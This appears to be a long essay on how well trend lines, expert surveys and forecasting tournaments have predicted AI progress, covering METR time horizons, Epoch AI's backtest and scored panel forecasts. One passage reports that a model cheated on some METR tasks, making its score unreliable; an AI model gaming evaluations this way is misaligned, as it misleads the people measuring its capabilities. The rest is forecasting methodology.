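A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that the combined growth of the drivers will stay constant. In the notation of the earlier worked example, total growth is *g* = *i* + *h* + *a*. The forecaster measures only *g*, so a wrong split of past progress between compute and algorithms does not affect the forecast.

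Trend extrapolation also requires no separate estimate of the correlations between inputs. If the standard deviations in that example describe yearly shocks, total growth has a standard deviation of 0.253 orders of magnitude when the shocks are independent and 0.316 when investment and algorithms have a correlation of +0.6. A forecaster building an input-decomposition model has to know the correlation to choose between these figures, but one who records total growth each year can measure its variation directly.

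Extrapolating a total growth rate can fail when the mix of drivers behind it changes. Suppose effective compute normally grows by 1.04 orders of magnitude a year, and a one-time change, such as a large shift of training compute into reinforcement learning, adds another 1.6 over two years. A trend line fitted before the change ends up 1.6 orders of magnitude too low. A line fitted to those two years has a slope of 1.84, so after another two years it is 1.6 too high. Forecasters cannot tell from the measurements alone which gains will recur.

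### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss and checked the answer against the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the average change per year, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each shock has a permanent effect. After an unusually good year, growth returns to its average rate but continues from the new level.

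The forecast starts from the latest value and continues at the average rate of the past *m* yearly changes. Over the next *t* years, new shocks accumulate and contribute *t* to the mean squared error, measured in units of *K*². The estimated average rate is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, which contributes *t*²/*m*. The full formula is

mean squared error / *K*² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

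where the fraction in front allows for having to estimate *K* from the same short record.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went through each technology's history year by year, fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

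Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between the shocks of neighbouring years. If one good year tends to follow another, the shocks offset each other less than independent ones would. Their model adds a fraction θ of last year's shock to this year's, and it matches the observed errors when θ is 0.63, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring years. A multi-year investment boom in AI could have the same effect, because it raises spending on both compute and research each year.

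The value of θ is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors, but a weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies is only 0.25. Some of the difference may come from lasting changes in trend that are present in their data but missing from their model.

For example, suppose a capability measure has grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for six years, and the yearly change has a standard deviation of 0.2. For a forecast five years ahead, *t* + *t*²/*m* is 5 + 25/6 = 9.17. Multiplying by 5/3 gives 15.3, whose square root is 3.9. The typical error is therefore 3.9 × 0.2 = 0.78 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 6, or about a year and a half of progress.

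| Years ahead | Typical error from a straight-line regression | Random walk | Random walk with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | Factor of 2.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | Factor of 3.4 | 22 | 56 |

(The formula for correlated shocks is only approximate with so short a record.)

An analyst who fits a straight line by ordinary regression greatly underestimates the error of long-range forecasts. The method assumes that each deviation is temporary and that the next value will return to the line, so it ignores how future shocks accumulate. The fitted line also tilts to follow past shocks, which makes the deviations around it smaller than the shocks were, about 0.155 instead of 0.2 in this example.

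Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used longer records. They present results for records of up to 16 years and found a similar pattern with up to 35 years, though only five technologies had that much data. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear decline in cost, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

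### The seven-month doubling time

METR published the best-known trend line in AI in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also noted that progress seemed faster from 2024 onward, but it had only six models to base this on.

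The evidence for a faster rate then grew. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, METR's figures implied a doubling time of about four months for models released since the start of 2024 and about three months for those from 2025 alone, though some of this change came from METR's new version of its tasks.

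Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling that horizon every seven months shows how far off the original trend line would have been.

| Model | Release | Original line | METR's measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | About 5 hours | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours | 4.7 |

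The line does not reach 12 hours until May 2027, 15 months after Opus 4.6 did. That measurement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is twice the line's value at the time. The change of tasks cannot explain the whole miss either, because METR measured Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. A four-month doubling time would have given 4.0 hours for Opus 4.5 and 6.0 for Opus 4.6, much closer to the measured values.

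Was this an unusually bad miss? In Farmer and Lafond's sample, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Their fitted relationship, in natural logarithms, is

*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

A seven-month doubling time corresponds to a rate of 1.19, which gives a *K* of 0.92, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. This *K* is twice the value in the worked example, so the typical error after one year would be 0.56 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.6. A miss by a factor of 4.7 after nearly a year is therefore not especially surprising. The relationship is only a rough guide here, since the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84.

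A high R-squared is little evidence that a trend line will forecast well, because almost any series that rises steadily will have one. METR's line looked very reliable because its R-squared was 0.98. The random walk in the worked example would typically give about 0.98 as well, and its five-year forecasts are off by a factor of 6.

### Recognising a break

A forecaster could not easily have told in time that the trend had changed. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises growth by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. In the worked example, the typical one-year error is 0.28, so a single year on the faster trend is hard to distinguish from a lucky year on the old one. After two years the gap is 0.77 and the typical error is 0.42, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

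Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the difficulty of extrapolating trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so in January she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The next month, METR published its result for Opus 4.6. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. By March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

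Departing from the trend had not always improved forecasts, however. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had produced faster progress, but not a very large jump.

Relying on recent data helps after a break but makes the forecast less precise. Using two years of the worked example's data instead of six raises *t* + *t*²/*m* for a five-year forecast from 9.2 to 17.5, so the typical error grows by 38%, before accounting for the difficulty of estimating *K* from two observations. But if growth has risen by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, keeping the old slope makes the five-year forecast 1.9 orders of magnitude too low, and the extra noise is worth accepting. When growth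 is stable, as it mostly was in Farmer and Lafond's sample, discarding old data only makes the forecast worse.

The scale can also account for part of an apparent break. Fithian found that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so time horizons rise easily through that range. This does not explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the leading models' time horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

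More recent time horizons are little help in choosing between the trends. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gives about 11.3 hours, leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Even the lowest figure is nearly three times the 4.1 hours expected from the original trend. But a four-month doubling time gives about 13 hours, and the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals a year and a half of progress at that rate, so the result cannot show whether growth has sped up again.

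### Epoch AI's backtest

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which of eight kinds of curve would have forecast recent progress best. Three were a single straight line, a line that could have a break, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five could bend upward with increasing strength, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later results. It then repeated the test, adding one observation to the fitted data each time, until it ran out of data. For the other measures, the first cutoff was between January 2024 and January 2025. The main score was the root mean square error over the six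 months after each cutoff.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, but that measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

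The ranking is not decisive. Epoch AI checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change the winner. On each of the three measures, several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the separate lines. Six months is too short to distinguish the curves from the lines, yet their forecasts for 2030 are very different. The ECI test also spans less than two years, so it contains fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods.

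The winning model also benefited from hindsight. Before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, nobody outside the labs could have fitted a separate line to such models or known that one was needed. A forecaster who extended the other models' slope of 6 ECI points a year would have been 16 points too low after two years, even without counting the initial jump. That is more than a year of progress at the actual rate of 14 points a year. The backtest shows how to describe the break afterward and how well the new line has held up since, but not that trend extrapolation could have predicted the break.

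The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's faster trend begins in early 2024 and includes models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so reasoning models could have continued an acceleration that had already begun.

### The plateau hypothesis

Two months before Epoch AI's test, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were just as consistent with a coming slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth in hours per year starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

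METR had rejected this kind of curve because it saw no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. If the curve is

*H* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

with ceiling *L* and midpoint *t*₀, then well before the midpoint *H* is close to *L*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves this early part unchanged. At a seven-month doubling time, a forecaster could raise the ceiling tenfold and move the midpoint back by 23 months with hardly any effect on the fit to early data.

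Ge and colleagues could estimate a midpoint only because the newest models seemed to lie on a straighter stretch of the curve. Their fit minimises errors in hours rather than in the logarithm of hours, so these few models largely determine the result. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this comparison disadvantages the exponential because METR fitted it by minimising errors in the logarithm.

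They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. They also point out that their more complex models have more parameters than METR's line. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

The simple logistic curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5, which came out two months after the fitted midpoint, had a time horizon of 2.3 hours. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is therefore below 4.6 hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15 used in the fit. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

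Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that is harder to refute. It multiplies one S-shaped curve for base models by another for reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough arrives. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint. If AI progress works this way, a straight trend depends on new techniques arriving at a steady pace to replace exhausted ones, which the past trend does not guarantee.

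This version makes a prediction about the second half of 2026, but by then the time horizon had become too unreliable to test it well. Other evidence does not show a plateau. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Also in November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

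The model's theory could still be right if AI-driven research was the next breakthrough, but its forecast of a plateau in mid-2026 would still be wrong. Epoch AI's backtest does not settle whether the theory is right, because none of its eight curves levels off.

### Whether the trend carries over to real work

Most of this record concerns tasks that a computer can check. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models perform worse on tasks requiring judgement, but they do not show how fast performance on those tasks is improving.

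Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts ECI scores into METR time horizons at 80% success and compares them with the length of real research tasks that AI completes equally reliably inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the frontier in September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

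A constant ratio of 33 would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies. If the gap keeps widening, no fixed delay will correct the forecast date.

Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, and the converted figures fall in a range where METR's own measurements are unreliable. Naam also responds to the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be very short and grow slowly even as the model improved. The gap looks smaller at 50% success, since OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

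## The record of expert surveys and forecasting panels

Human forecasters can consider things a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method with only one published result or a company's plans to spend more. Survey and tournament organisers have scored several sets of forecasts about AI. Most of the scored questions were about benchmarks, and nearly all looked ahead three years or less.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

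In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

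| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Contestants had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, but that explains only part of the miss. Eli Lifland, a contestant, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the limit, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, faced no such limit and gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50.3% even by 2026.

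The size of the MATH miss depended heavily on timing. A model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark scores had jumped like this before. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

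The second year's forecasts varied more in quality. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range. Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining two methods already published by then would have given 74.2%. His own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were much better. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th.

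Steinhardt based part of his MATH forecast on a list of possible improvements. He forgot that larger models would also be trained on more text, which lowered his estimate. He also overlooked that the next model to set the record might be trained on less mathematics than Minerva, which raised it. The errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was probably more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

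### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In this 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about global risks and technology, including those on training spending and algorithmic progress described earlier. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to AI achievements that later happened.

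| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes all depended on better language models, so anyone who underestimated those models would probably have missed all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000, but this treats the outcomes as independent, so it probably overstates how unlucky the forecasters were.

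Some of the superforecasters' early ranges were also much too narrow. In the first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, unlike in AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

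Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of all forecasts was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

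### How AI researchers changed their dates

Forecasts in large surveys of AI researchers are too long-range to score, but the revisions between surveys are informative. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

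These revisions differ greatly in years but are almost the same in proportion. After allowing for the year between the surveys, the expected wait fell by 35% for the first milestone and 34% for the second. The formula *t* = *D* / *g* gives about the same reductions if researchers left both gaps unchanged and raised their estimate of growth by about half. One possible reading is that researchers came to expect faster progress in general, which may have moved both dates, but the surveys did not ask for growth rates.

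Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking about the same milestone can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of news can. The 13-year revision would therefore mean little if the organisers had also changed how they asked.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and social media. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group expected much faster progress than most experts did. Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and Epoch AI calculated how many of those ranges contained the actual result.

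| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
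| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look excellent, but the FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, almost exactly the actual result.

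The misses in percentage points are also hard to compare, because scores move more slowly near the ceiling. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low, but on the S-shaped curve from the earlier example, each error equals a little under 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The Cybench error equals about 0.5 orders of magnitude. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because those scores would draw attention to the danger of their models. The OSWorld result is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

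The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much language models could help people without expert knowledge of biology.

### The revenue miss

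The largest miss was on AI companies' revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast even though the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Some may have confused annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) with revenue for the whole year. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because the survey supplied an annualized starting figure and many people probably just multiplied it.

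The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from a base that was too low, while revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The forecast was too low by 0.28 orders of magnitude, of which 0.13 came from the outdated base and 0.15 from underestimated growth.

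An error in forecasting revenue can affect later forecasts of capability, because revenue helps pay for compute. If research compute exceeded expectations by the same factor as revenue, and algorithms followed compute as in the halved-compute example, effective compute would eventually be 0.52 orders of magnitude higher than forecast, or about six months of growth. The actual effect depends on how investors respond, since developers also spend investors' money. The effect would hardly have shown in the 2025 benchmark results, because developers had probably paid for most of that year's models with money they already had.

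Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made nearly the same mistake. She had forecast $17 billion, as she recounts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. For December 2026 she raised her median to $110 billion, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an estimated $105 billion.

### Forecasts that were too fast

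Cotra's other errors were mostly in the opposite direction. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. Forecasts by AI Futures Project staff show a similar pattern. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two.

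Forecasters have also overestimated how fast the public would react. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. Some who forecast over 5% expected job losses and safety concerns to attract much more attention.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, but the direction of the error depends a lot on who the forecasters are. Superforecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks, while AI Digest's more bullish respondents were roughly right. Individual public predictions have sometimes been far too aggressive. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates mostly false.

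### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more varied group. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the questions concern 2027 or later, but some of the answers are already out of date.

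In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the original FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. Only 23% expected a score of 90% or more by then. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a harder set that the forecasts did not cover. AI has therefore almost certainly passed 75% on the original problems, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

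The panel's later forecasts for METR's time horizon were also conservative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that would be reached by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The experts' median implies a doubling time of seven months, the same as METR's original trend. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

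Experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 8 hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Starting from Mythos's result, the horizon would reach 8 hours in early 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' median forecast therefore implies a marked slowdown, although most panelists probably answered before METR published the result.

The same survey also covered a much broader milestone, which the institute calls artificial general intelligence. To qualify, an AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

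These dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which both groups consider only 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date is about 2057, not 2050. This figure is approximate because it interpolates between their conditional median and their 75% date of 2065, and combines medians from separate questions. The milestone also counts as reached only when most of the panel agrees that such AI exists.

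Wording has caused other problems for the panel. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because respondents interpreted it in opposite ways. They also asked what share of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the average answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objects that someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and the report would present that answer as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

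### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter less than 30%.

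AI took about a year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checking programs.

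Neither solution settles the panel's question yet, because the question's rules require the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to accept the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. This process took seven years for the only prize problem solved before 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

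The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will therefore probably earn a good score, although AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. Some panelists gave low probabilities because of the two-year wait, and they may well be right. Others argued that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs or entirely new kinds of AI, and the proofs have made those arguments outdated. An accuracy score will not distinguish between the two groups. These forecasts predate both solutions, so they cannot show how the panel has revised its expectations since.

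Other forecasts were also late. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a journal. In late 2025, a larger group put the next solution by anyone at September 2031, with a middle 50% range from October 2028 to February 2036, according to the page for isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

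Aidan McLau overestimated the speed of progress, but his forecast was closer than any of these medians. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this false, though OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution less than nine months after the deadline.

### Why more respondents help only up to a point

Averaging cannot remove an error that all respondents share, so the earlier formula for correlated forecasts applies to people as well as to models. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the variation in their panel's answers, and individuals' stated uncertainty about their own forecasts accounts for the other 49%. If the disagreement is all individual error, and the stated uncertainty all concerns things that nobody on the panel knows, any two panelists'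 errors have a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging ten people then reduces the typical error by 26%, and averaging all 339 reduces it by 29%.

This calculation assumes that forecasters know how uncertain they should be. If they all rely on the same wrong number, the error will not show up as disagreement. AI Digest's outdated revenue figure, for example, would have pulled the median down however many people answered. The o3 announcement also shifted many respondents' FrontierMath forecasts in the same direction at once.

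Organisers can remove some shared errors by checking starting figures and testing how people interpret a question. They can do less about later surprises, which forecasters have to allow for in their ranges. The evidence on whether forecasters do this is mixed. In the AI Digest survey, 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to ideal. But those 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes and came from people who chose to give them. The ranges missed the result most often on revenue and Cybench, where the median forecast was also far too low.

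Accuracy on short-term questions has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its 2022 participants' accuracy on those short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests that the two groups may agree about next year's scores but disagree about the date partly because some of them consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress toward such machines.

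## Which structure forecasts better

Forecasters have mostly used input models, trend extrapolation and expert judgment to answer different questions about different dates, so the methods' separate records cannot show which structure is more accurate. A fair test applies several methods to the same outcomes. The largest such tests cover the costs of ordinary technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals.

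### A driver against the calendar

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared two laws on 51 technologies. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by a fixed percentage. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. They fitted both laws to short stretches of past data, usually six years, and forecast up to 20 years ahead.

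The two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

The algebra explains the near tie. Let *y* be the logarithm of cost and *x* the logarithm of cumulative production. Under Wright's law, the yearly change in cost is

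*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = ω(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

where ω measures how strongly cost responds to production and ηₜ is a random shock. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, then *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ equals *r* every year, and

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = ω*r* + ηₜ

This is Moore's law with a yearly change of μ = ω*r*. For solar panels, ω was −0.380 and *r* was 0.318, so μ was −0.121, which matches the average yearly change measured directly from prices.

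The same holds for AI if *y* is capability and *x* is training compute. A forecaster who estimates how capability depends on compute, and then extends compute at its past rate, gets the same forecast as one who extends the capability trend directly. Including compute changes the forecast only if its growth varies.

Lafond and colleagues' error formula shows how much difference. For a forecast *t* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the mean squared error in units of the shock variance is

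*t* + (*t*²/*m*) × *r*_f² / (*s*² + *r*_p²)

Here *r*_p and *r*_f are the driver's past and future growth rates, and *s* is the standard deviation of its past yearly growth. With perfectly steady growth, the last fraction is 1 and the formula is the same as for a time trend. When past growth has fluctuated a lot, ω is easier to estimate, so the error is smaller. For solar panels *s* was 0.133, which lowers the typical error of a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes by only 4%.

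Cumulative production seldom fluctuates much, because adding up many years of output smooths out the good and bad years. Davidson's model has a similar difficulty, since it relates software and hardware progress to cumulative research spending.

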